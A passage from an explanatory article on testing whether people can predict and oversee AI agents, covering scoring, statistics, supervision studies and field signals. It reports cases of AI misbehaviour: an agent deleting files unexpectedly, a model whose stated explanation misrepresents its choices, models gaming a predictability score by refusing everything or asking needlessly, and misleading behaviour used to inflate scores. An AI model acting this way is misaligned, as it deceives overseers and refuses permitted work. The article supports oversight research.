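| Edit distance between predicted and actual sequences | Getting most steps right, in order | A serious mistake counts no more than a trivial one |
| Agreement rating | Lack of surprise | People approve of steps they could not have predicted |

In the invented study, the options for the shared drive are "archive the old exports", "delete them", "compress them" and "something else". Someone who guesses at random will be right a quarter of the time, and the list also suggests archiving to people who hadn't thought of it. The team can measure how much the list helps by asking for a written prediction before showing it. If 18 of the 40 observers write "archive" unprompted and 26 choose it from the list, the list probably helped about eight people. The written prediction has to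 come first because seeing the options would influence it.

Observers should also be able to say that they can't tell. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* reports how often its model judges guessed, how accurate those guesses were, and how accurate the judges were overall. If 30 of 40 observers answer and 24 are right, these figures are 75, 80 and 60 per cent. Publishing only the 80 per cent would hide the ten observers who couldn't tell.

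Free text avoids suggesting answers, but someone has to decide which answers count as correct. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) describes a model that predicts what a person will do next on a computer. A language model rates how similar each prediction is to what the person did, and a rating above 0.5 out of 1 counts as a success. Predictions rated around 0.5 often capture what the person was trying to do but miss details or skip a few actions. By this standard, 26 per cent of the most confident predictions succeeded.

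This standard may be too lenient for an AI agent. The prediction "It will deal with the old exports" captures the intent whether the agent archives the files or deletes them. The team should write down which differences matter before anyone marks the answers. Two people should then mark a sample without knowing which display or agent each answer came from.

Edit distance suits predictions of several steps. It counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the predicted sequence into the actual one. In their experiment with numbered targets, Fisac and colleagues measured both edit distance and the share of completely correct predictions. The two measures showed similar patterns. The researchers based their statistical tests on edit distance because it also reflects partly correct answers.

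Partial credit makes guessing look better, though. With three targets left to visit, a random order is completely right one time in six, but it scores 44 per cent on average if the score is one minus the edit distance divided by three. The measure is also less suitable for software. Suppose the agent finds duplicates, checks the backup, archives the exports and deletes the originals. A prediction that swaps the first two steps is two edits away, while one that leaves out the backup check is only one edit away, although that check may be the step the user cares about most.

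Time to a correct answer has a different problem, because an average of those times leaves out people who never answer correctly. If ten observers recognise an agent's goal at the first pause and the other 30 never do, the average is excellent even though three-quarters of the observers failed. The team should instead report the share of observers who are right at each pause. It could also count an observer as having recognised the goal only from the point after which their answer stays right, so that a lucky guess they later abandon doesn't count.

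### Scoring stated probabilities

A choice from a list does not distinguish between an observer who is almost certain and one who is barely leaning towards an answer. Asking for percentages does. The usual way to score them is the Brier score, which Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give for any number of options. In the version where lower is better, it is

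Brier score = Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability the observer gave to option i, and oᵢ is 1 for the option that occurred and 0 for the others. Σ means the sum over all the options. Suppose an observer gives archiving 0.6, deleting 0.2, compressing 0.1 and "something else" 0.1. If the agent archives the exports, the score is 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.22. If it deletes them, the score is 0.6² + 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 1.02. A perfect forecast scores 0, complete certainty in the wrong option scores 2, and giving all four options the same probability scores 0.75.

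Gneiting and Raftery call a scoring rule strictly proper if people get their best expected score only by stating what they believe. The Brier score is strictly proper. The observer above can expect a score of 0.58 by answering honestly, and a worse score of 0.80 by claiming to be certain of archiving.

The linear score, which averages the probability that people gave to whatever happened, rewards exaggeration. Higher scores are better under this rule, and the same observer can expect 0.42 by answering honestly but 0.60 by claiming certainty.

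The problem also affects early weighting, which follows the same idea as Dragan and Srinivasa's legibility formula. Suppose a colleague who has not read the request gives the agent's true goal a probability of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 at three successive pauses. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, the score is

(3 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.9) ÷ 6 = 0.58

The score describes reasonably well how the colleague's belief developed, but it has the same flaw as the linear score if used to rank or pay observers. The team could apply the same weights to Brier scores instead. If there were only two possible goals, the three Brier scores would be 0.72, 0.18 and 0.02, with a weighted average of 0.42. The weights depend on judgement in either case, so the team should choose them in advance and also publish the result for each pause.

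The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, is −ln(p), where p is the probability a person gave to what happened. The penalty is infinite if they gave it 0 per cent, so one careless zero among 480 answers could make the average useless. The Brier score can't exceed 2, which makes it safer for people with no practice in forecasting.

A proper rule protects against exaggeration in theory, but paying people according to one can backfire. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020), in *Belief Elicitation*, studied the binarized scoring rule, which turns a score of this kind into a chance of winning a prize. When participants received full information about the incentives, error rates exceeded 40 per cent, and only 15 per cent of participants consistently reported the truth. Participants were most truthful when the researchers withheld the numerical details. In the published version, Danz, Vesterlund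 and Wilson (2022) add that the errors pull answers towards the middle of the scale, so observers who were sure of their predictions would look hesitant.

*A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, compared the binarized rule and another complex payment method with simply asking people. According to a summary of the study, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, both methods took longer and felt harder, and neither made answers more accurate on average. The binarized rule produced larger errors than simply asking, even among people who were good with numbers. A flat payment and a plain request for percentages therefore seem better for an online test, and the team can still use the Brier score to analyse the answers.

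### Half of the possible gain

The same accuracy can be impressive or poor, depending on how much accuracy is possible. *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017) gives the example of 55 per cent accuracy, which is remarkable for predicting whether a share price will rise but very weak for predicting a planet's movement.

For an agent, the two reference points are the baseline and the ceiling. In the invented study, the baseline is 50 per cent, from another 40 people who read the 12 requests without watching any of the runs. Restarts put the ceiling at 80 per cent. The corrected score is

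(accuracy − baseline) ÷ (ceiling − baseline) = (0.65 − 0.50) ÷ (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.5

Watching the agent therefore gave people half of the improvement that was possible.

Researchers in other fields use much the same formula. Gneiting and Raftery describe it as the skill score that weather forecasters use. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) uses it to measure how close theories of human behaviour come to the best possible prediction. One theory of how people choose between risky options captured 95 per cent of the achievable improvement. Its errors were still large because people's choices vary so much. The best model of how people perceive randomness captured only 24 per cent.

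In the invented study, setting the ceiling at 100 per cent would understate what observers had learned. It would give a score of 0.3 instead of 0.5, because it would count the agent's own variation as observers' error. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses a ceiling of 100 per cent to measure how much a model's explanation of one answer helps other models predict its answer to a similar question. Across 18 models, explanations raised accuracy by about 4 to 11 percentage points, which closed 11 to 37 per cent of the gap to perfect prediction. A ceiling of 100 per cent is reasonable for models that nearly always answer the same question in the same way.

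Mayne and colleagues also warn that the corrected score becomes unstable when the baseline is close to the ceiling. If the baseline were 78 per cent and the ceiling 80, a one-point change in accuracy would move the corrected score by half its range. The team should therefore calculate the score once from the averages over all tasks, not separately for each task, and always publish the accuracy, baseline and ceiling used to calculate it.

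Brier scores also need to be compared with the best achievable score. At a point where the agent archives in 80 per cent of restarts, deletes in 15 per cent and asks the user in 5 per cent, even an observer who knew these exact frequencies would average 0.335, rather than a perfect 0. The team could use 0.335 as the best achievable score at that point. Gneiting and Raftery caution that skill scores are generally not proper, even when they are based on a proper scoring rule, so a Brier score adjusted for this limit is for reporting results and not for rewarding observers.

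### Why 480 answers are not 480 facts

If the agent does something odd in one task, most of the 40 observers will get that task wrong. Their wrong answers all come from one surprising thing about the agent, so a margin of error calculated as if all 480 answers were independent will be too narrow.

The design effect, a formula from survey research, shows by how much:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

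Here m is the number of answers per task and ρ is the within-task correlation. ρ is 0 if one person's result on a task doesn't help predict another's, and 1 if, on each task, everyone is right or everyone is wrong. With 40 answers per task and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 0.2 × 39 = 8.8. Dividing the 480 answers by 8.8 gives an effective sample of about 55. The 95 per cent margin of error around the accuracy of 65 per cent is then about 13 percentage points, instead of the 4 points that 480 independent answers would give.

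Corrections of this size are not unusual. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated the same correction for language model tests that contain groups of related questions. On DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. Miller recommends publishing the number of groups next to the number of questions.

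The table shows what the team could gain from changing the design, assuming the same accuracy and correlation:

| Tasks | Answers per task | Total answers | Effective sample | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 40 | 480 | 55 | 13 |
| 12 | 80 | 960 | 57 | 12 |
| 24 | 20 | 480 | 100 | 9 |
| 24 | 40 | 960 | 109 | 9 |
| 48 | 10 | 480 | 171 | 7 |

Doubling the number of observers hardly helps, because 12 tasks cannot give an effective sample above 60, however many observers there are. Spreading the same 480 answers over 48 tasks roughly halves the margin of error. The extra tasks cost more to prepare, because each needs a recording and its own restarts, but they are a much better use of the budget than extra observers.

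Robot studies have tended to plan the number of participants more carefully than the number of movements. Wallkotter and colleagues calculated in advance how many participants they needed, but filmed only eight movements. They had enough participants to show how clear each movement was, but eight movements are few for deciding which legibility formula works best in general.

The online experiment by Fisac and colleagues shows the same limit. Two hundred people made about 9,000 predictions, but the analysis accounted for some target layouts being harder than others. The main comparison between the three robots then had 42 degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent facts behind it. This is consistent with the 45 combinations of 15 layouts and three robots.

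Even the 13-point margin is a little too small. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites a common guideline that corrections for grouped data need about 50 groups. With 11 to 20 groups, a test that should raise a false alarm 5 per cent of the time does so 8 to 12 per cent of the time. The invented study has 12 groups. The formula also doesn't account for each observer answering 12 times, or for some observers predicting better than others. A mixed-effects model, which estimates differences between tasks and between people at the same time, can account for both.

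The wide margin also makes the corrected score uncertain. If the true accuracy could be anywhere from 52 to 78 per cent, observers may have achieved anywhere from 8 to 92 per cent of the possible gain, even if the baseline and the ceiling are known exactly.

Comparing accuracy with the baseline task by task narrows this range. Miller recommends this paired comparison whenever two models answer the same questions, because questions that are hard for one are often hard for the other. If the team treated the observers who predicted from the request and those who watched the agent as unrelated groups, the gain of 15 points would have a margin of about 18, so watching might not have helped at all. But suppose both groups mostly did badly on the same tasks, with a correlation of 0.8 between their accuracies. The margin would then shrink to about 8 points, so watching would clearly have helped,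 and the corrected score would lie between roughly a quarter and three quarters.

### Confident errors and costly moments

In three of the 12 tasks, the team paused the run where the agent was able to do damage. The observers stated how likely they thought their chosen answer was, and the team counted any answer given at least 80 per cent as confident:

| | Answers | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confident answers | Confident but wrong |
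|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine routine tasks | 360 | 73% | 65% | 120 | 12 (10%) |
| Three high-consequence tasks | 120 | 40% | 69% | 40 | 20 (50%) |
| All tasks | 480 | 65% | 66% | 160 | 32 (20%) |

Confidence matches accuracy almost perfectly overall, but people are underconfident about routine steps and far too confident about steps where a mistake would be serious. Half of their confident answers about the latter are wrong, and these are the steps where a user is most likely to look away when they should be watching.

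Confidence can be compared directly with accuracy if it is given as a percentage. If a person rates their confidence 4 out of 5 and is right 65 per cent of the time, nobody can tell whether they are overconfident. Combining confidence and accuracy into one number also hides overconfidence. In their follow-up on exaggerated paths, Dragan and Srinivasa counted confidence in a wrong answer as negative. On their scale from 1 to 7, a group averages zero if half the people are certain and right and the other half are certain and wrong. A group of people who are all guessing and know it also averages zero.

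The team should also look for tasks where nearly everyone's prediction was wrong. Mayne and colleagues count an explanation as highly misleading if all five models that read it predict wrongly, which happened in 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it swerved, which is the opposite of what someone who believed the explanation would have predicted.

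In the invented study, the agent deleted files in one of the high-consequence tasks, and only six of the 40 observers foresaw it. That task produced 15 of the 32 confident errors. The agent did no harm in the other two high-consequence tasks. Observers gave 38 wrong answers on those, but only five were false alarms, in which they expected a deletion. In the rest, they mistook one harmless step for another. Missed deletions and false alarms should be reported in separate columns, because a user may lose files to a missed deletion but may spend only a minute checking a false alarm.

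Predictions can correlate highly with behaviour and still contain this kind of error. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people read a chatbot's instructions and predicted which traits it would show. Their predictions correlated with the measured traits, but they overestimated desirable traits and underestimated undesirable ones such as sycophancy (the tendency to flatter and agree). Suppose the agent deletes files in 60, 20 and 10 per cent of restarts at the three high-consequence points, and observers on average predict 30, 10 and 5 per cent. The correlation is perfect, but observers expect only half the deletions that occur. The team should therefore compare the average stated probability of a harmful action with how often the agent takes it.

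Three tasks are too few for a meaningful margin of error. The team should publish the counts for each task and treat the 40 per cent accuracy as a warning to investigate. If these moments are the main reason for the test, the next version should include many more of them.

### A reporting checklist

A published result should include:

- who the observers were, what they saw, and the exact question and answer options
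- the scoring rule, any weights, and whether the team chose them before seeing the answers
- the number of tasks, pause points, observers and answers, and how many people the team excluded
- accuracy, baseline and ceiling, with the corrected score beside them
- a margin of error that allows for repeated answers to the same task and from the same person
- how many people answered "something else" or "can't tell"
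- average confidence next to accuracy, and the number of confident errors
- separate results for high-consequence pause points, with missed harms and false alarms
- the result for every task, including those that nearly everyone got wrong

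## What a high score shows about a deployed agent

Suppose the team repeats its test with more tasks, and people now predict the agent almost as well as the ceiling allows. That score would not show that users can oversee the agent, or that the agent is safe to leave alone with the shared drive. To oversee the agent, a user also has to be watching at the right moment, recognise a fault and be able to do something about it.

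*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers oversee agents by setting limits in advance, planning together with the agent, monitoring it as it works and reviewing what it has done. Good predictions should help with the first three, but probably help less with review, because by then the agent has acted and the developer has to judge whether the result is right.

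### Missing a fault in finished work

*Looks Fine to Me*, an October 2026 study, tested this kind of review and found that people stayed confident about defects they had missed. Each of its 36 participants did six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied checks in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, where it passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. Participants could read, run and change the code, and knew that the checks covered only basic functionality.

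Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases. The share ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another, but confidence hardly varied. In the first round, it averaged 4.30 out of 5 when people had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. They then saw the results for their first three solutions and did better in the second round, fixing 51 per cent of silent defects, up from 28 per cent in the first. Their confidence was still a poor guide to whether they had fixed the defect, averaging 4.22 when they had and 3.94 when they hadn't.

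In 65 of the 71 cases, participants checked the code beyond what was required, but only 35 cases produced evidence of the defect, and in five of those the participant didn't recognise what it meant. In one task, the code was meant to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not have exposed this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero.

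This study is evidence only about supervision, because nobody in it predicted what the agent would do. In a prediction test, participants could have scored well by correctly saying that the agent would write a function that passed the checks. To find out whether people can foresee faults, a tester would have to ask something like "Which requirement is the agent most likely to get wrong?"

Experience with AI agents had no measurable relation to fixing defects, though it might well improve predictions. Skill in Python was related to fixing them. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent and the six beginners fixed 17 per cent, but these are small groups.

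### Stepping in when something looks wrong

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied people watching an agent at work. Dark patterns are page designs that manipulate people, such as a consent box that is already ticked. The researchers built 16 mock websites with one dark pattern each. Twenty-two people did eight tasks themselves and supervised the agent Operator on the other eight by watching recordings, which they could pause, or skip if they disagreed with what the agent was doing.

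Participants typically stepped in at the first sign of something unexpected, such as when the agent didn't scroll through the terms and conditions. This kept some of them out of traps they hadn't noticed. The researchers didn't score anyone's predictions, but this behaviour suggests that expectations matter for supervision.

How much supervision helped is less clear. Tang and colleagues write that people were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks when they supervised the agent. Their published rates show an improvement in ten tasks, no change in four and a decline in two. Some of the improvement also came from the agent. When Operator worked alone, it avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. On those 11 tasks, supervised runs avoided the trap at least 91 per cent of the time. The other five went much worse:

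| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Consent box ticked in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25% | 50% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Each figure comes from only about 11 people. In the last row's case, participants often thought having to register was normal. Someone who expects the agent to open an account has no reason to stop it, so an accurate expectation can make supervision worse.

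Supervising also narrowed people's attention. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66 per cent of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59 per cent of the tasks they did themselves. One participant said of the products the agent had not picked, "I did not even see other ones."

### Correcting a robot arm

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing prediction, because a person who corrects a robot is in effect predicting that it is about to fail. Sixty people each supervised an arm that put 64 coloured shapes into matching holes, and they pushed the arm to the right place when they thought it needed help. Without corrections, the arm would have succeeded in 75 per cent of trials for half the participants and 25 per cent for the others. Within each half, ten people saw legible motion, ten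 saw predictable motion and ten saw motion that at first headed for the wrong holes.

Legible motion did not significantly improve people's accuracy in telling successes from failures. With ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. A simpler possible explanation is that participants responded late. When they corrected legible or predictable motion, the arm had on average completed 84 to 96 per cent of its path, and by then almost any path makes the goal obvious. Legible motion helps early on, but the promised bonus depended on successful trials and not on speed, so participants could wait without reducing it. A user of a deployed agent can't wait like this if the agent's next command deletes a folder.

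The arm's competence did affect corrections, but it is unclear in which direction. Wang and colleagues had expected people to trust the competent robot too much and miss more of its failures. They report the opposite, with people missing 11.3 per cent of the less competent robot's failures and 2.8 per cent of the competent one's. These figures conflict with another in the paper. The less competent robot was due to fail 48 times, so missing 11.3 per cent would mean about five missed failures per person, or roughly a quarter of the trials that person left alone. The paper puts that share at 4 per cent. All the figures fit reasonably well if the labels for the two robots were swapped, in which case the original expectation was correct. Someone would have to recheck the data to be sure.

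### Four combinations

A prediction test shows whether people foresaw what an agent did, but not whether they should have wanted it. On the shared drive, all four combinations are possible:

| | People predicted it | People did not predict it |
|---|---|---|
| **Good result** | The agent archives the old video exports | The agent finds 30 copies of one large video, keeps one and replaces the rest with links to it |
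| **Harmful result** | The agent deletes everything older than a year, including signed contracts | The agent misreads a folder name and deletes the only copy of a project |

Two agents can have the same score but do very different amounts of harm. In an invented example, people correctly predict 70 of each agent's 100 runs, so both agents score 70 per cent. Agent A does harm in three runs, one of which people predicted correctly, while Agent B does harm in 35, of which people predicted 20 correctly. A tester should therefore have someone judge the outcome of each run separately, without knowing what the observers predicted.

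The two kinds of harm also need different remedies. A rule that protects the folder would prevent the loss of the contracts. Better predictions would not, because everyone already knew that the agent deletes old files. Nobody could have written a rule in advance for the misread folder name, so in that case the user needs a backup or a chance to approve the deletion.

### When a better method surprises people

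The agent that replaced 29 videos with links would lower its score by doing something clever. There is a good case for tolerating this, because the user asked for space, not a particular method, and an agent that only did what its users would have thought of could never improve on their ideas. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026), which trains language models to match their behaviour to their own explanations, warns that such training may discourage effective strategies that are hard to put into words. The AI in the spaceship game was harder to predict than the human player but landed just as often.

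The argument against this is that a user can't tell at the time whether a surprising action is clever. Halfway through the task, the trace would show the agent removing one video after another. A careful user would stop it and lose the benefit. A user who had learned that the agent's odd moves usually turn out well might let it continue, and would probably also do so if it had misread a folder name.

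The harm from a surprising method depends largely on whether the user can still undo the action. If the agent keeps the removed copies for a week, the surprise does little more than briefly alarm the user.

A tester could also find out whether the method still surprises people after they have seen it. Observers would see the method once, with an explanation, and then predict what the agent will do on a new task where the same method applies. If they predict well, the method was only unfamiliar, but if they still can't, users will have to keep relying on checking the result.

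### Turning the score into a target

Once developers train an agent to raise its score, or customers use the score to choose products, it may no longer measure what it was meant to. For example, an agent could become very predictable by asking permission before every step or by refusing anything unusual.

*Self-CTRL* gives some evidence of what such training does. In one experiment, a small language model generated rules describing how it handled certain kinds of request, such as those involving personal data. The researchers then trained its behaviour to fit those rules. They had to add a reward for engaging with requests, because a model could otherwise be perfectly consistent by stating that it refuses every request and then refusing them all.

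Another model then predicted whether the model being trained would comply with or refuse 400 borderline requests. Without seeing the rules, it was right 73.0 per cent of the time before the training and 78.5 per cent afterwards. In a comparison where the training used no stated rules, accuracy rose further, to 81.5 per cent. Pres and colleagues think that training the model's behaviour to fit vague rules moved it towards a generic, well-behaved default, which an outsider can guess without seeing any rules. Judging from their figures, showing the rules to the predictor after the training lowered its accuracy to about 72 per cent.

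The training did make the model safer. Attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time, down from 15 per cent. The model also refused 10 per cent of harmless requests, up from 1 per cent. The predictor was a model choosing between only two outcomes, so the training could affect people's predictions of an agent's actions differently.

The result affects which number to publish. Training for raw accuracy rewards a developer for making an agent more generic, because people can then predict it better from the request alone. The baseline rises along with the accuracy. Training for the corrected score has a different weakness, because it rewards behaviour that people can't guess from the request but can guess after a few steps. An agent could achieve that with odd opening moves that reveal what it will do next, like the robot that was easy to predict after two visits but infuriated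 people before then.

Users' reactions are not a safe target either. In *Planning for Signaling in Low-Trust Environments* (Rani, Caglar and Sreedharan, 2026), 30 people played caretakers who had to protect a valuable item from a simulated robot whose intent they did not know. Each person saw three kinds of behaviour, none of which harmed the item. One robot took the most efficient route, one kept well away from the item, and one first made itself unable to harm it, for example by closing the door to the room.

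Eight of the 30 people stopped the robot that gave up its ability to do harm, four stopped the efficient one and two stopped the one that kept its distance. Rani and colleagues suggest that the first robot alarmed people because it had to go near the item. People also rated its next action as harder to predict than that of the robot that kept its distance (4.80 against 5.70 out of 7), but nobody had to make a prediction. A developer who picked the design that users stopped least often, or rated most predictable, would reject the only one that offered a guarantee.

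Planning research also studies behaviour designed to mislead observers, and a developer could use its methods to get a misleadingly high score. Customers comparing products should therefore insist on tasks the developers haven't seen, the same display and kind of observer for each product, and a count of harmful outcomes alongside the score.

### Choosing versions, approval points and warnings

Comparing versions of one agent is probably the safest use of the score, because the tester can keep the tasks, display and observers the same. Users may also want to compare agents on their own work. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) turns a recorded coding session into a simulated user who responds to what a new agent does. Sixteen people read replays of their own sessions with three agents. Fourteen then changed their ranking of the agents, and ten changed their first choice.

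Those rankings were preferences, not predictions, but similar replays could supply pause points from a user's own projects, where the user could try to predict what the new agent will do before switching to it. But in about half of the replays that Kim and colleagues examined, the simulated user's messages included requests for extra work that the real user had never asked for.

A prediction test can also help a team decide where an agent should stop for approval. Asking too often doesn't work well. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 per cent of requests to run a single action, but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents. The company also had 1,053 paid testers work through a session that included one request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent refused it. The refusal rate was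 about 17 per cent when the request came early in the session and about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more others.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most such requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Users may also reject a plan because they have changed their minds rather than found a mistake. Still, the drop over a session suggests that each unnecessary request makes the next one less effective.

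The team could reserve approval requests for actions that are hard to undo and that people predict badly, such as the deletion that only six of 40 observers foresaw in the hypothetical study. It could drop the requests for harmless steps that nearly everyone predicts. If people correctly predict a harmful action, always blocking it is better than asking for approval, because users may have become used to approving it.

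An overall score of 0.5 would mean nothing to most users. A specific warning would be more useful, such as "In our tests, 34 of 40 new users did not expect this agent to delete files." Nobody appears to have tested such warnings. The team could show one to half of a new group and check whether that half predicts deletions better than the other half, without also expecting deletions where none occur.

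### What the law asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice anomalies and unexpected performance, and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The article does not require a prediction test or set a minimum score. Its requirements would probably apply to an agent that screens job applicants but not to one that tidies a shared drive.

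A provider could use a prediction test to support one part of this, because people can notice unexpected performance only if they expected something else. *Looks Fine to Me* shows why that would not be enough. The provider would also need to plant faults in the agent's work and measure how many of the faults people find and correct.

In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, the US standards agency NIST asks organisations to define, assess and document their human oversight processes, but it doesn't prescribe a prediction test either. Technical standards for particular products can be more specific, so providers have to check which ones apply to theirs.

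### Signals from everyday use

Tests before release can't cover everything. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that developers build agents to be flexible, so nobody can list all their possible actions and failures in advance. Once an agent is in use, a team can also track how often users interrupt it or undo its work. These signals come from real tasks with real stakes and take little effort to collect.

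*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from developers who had agreed to share them. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5 per cent of turns. In another 45.7 per cent, they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. About 59 per cent of the agents' code ended up in the version that users saved to the project. These developers were early adopters, and a language model classified their responses, so the figures are only a rough guide to other users.

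None of these signals measures surprise directly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) lists common reasons why users interrupt the company's coding agent, as classified by Anthropic's own model. Users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent of cases, and the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent. In another 7 per cent, users had received enough help to continue by themselves.

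The signals also change as users gain experience. New users interrupted the agent in about 5 per cent of turns and experienced users in about 9 per cent. But experienced users were about twice as likely to let it run without approving each action. A rising interruption rate could mean that the agent has got worse, that users have become better at spotting problems, or that they have stopped approving every step and now step in later.

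How much work users undo is just as ambiguous. When agents wrote nearly all the code in a session, users kept 65 per cent of what the agent produced, compared with 56 per cent when they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues note that the agents' work may have been better in those sessions, or users may have looked at it less closely. Users also can't undo a fault they haven't found, so this measure would have counted the silent defects that most participants missed as successes.

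More detailed records can help narrow down why users take over from an agent. For agents that work in a web browser, *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) measures how often and at what point in the task users take over, how much they do themselves, and whether they hand control back. For example, a user who takes over just before a deletion and then hands control back probably objected to that step, while one who takes over near the end and keeps control may just have wanted to finish the task themselves.

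Prediction tests and field signals are most useful together. If people predict an agent well but often interrupt it, they probably know what it will do and don't want it. If they predict it badly and often interrupt it, they are at least noticing the surprises. The most worrying case is an agent that people predict badly and rarely interrupt, because they may not be watching. In that case, the team could check a random sample of runs for changes that users haven't noticed.
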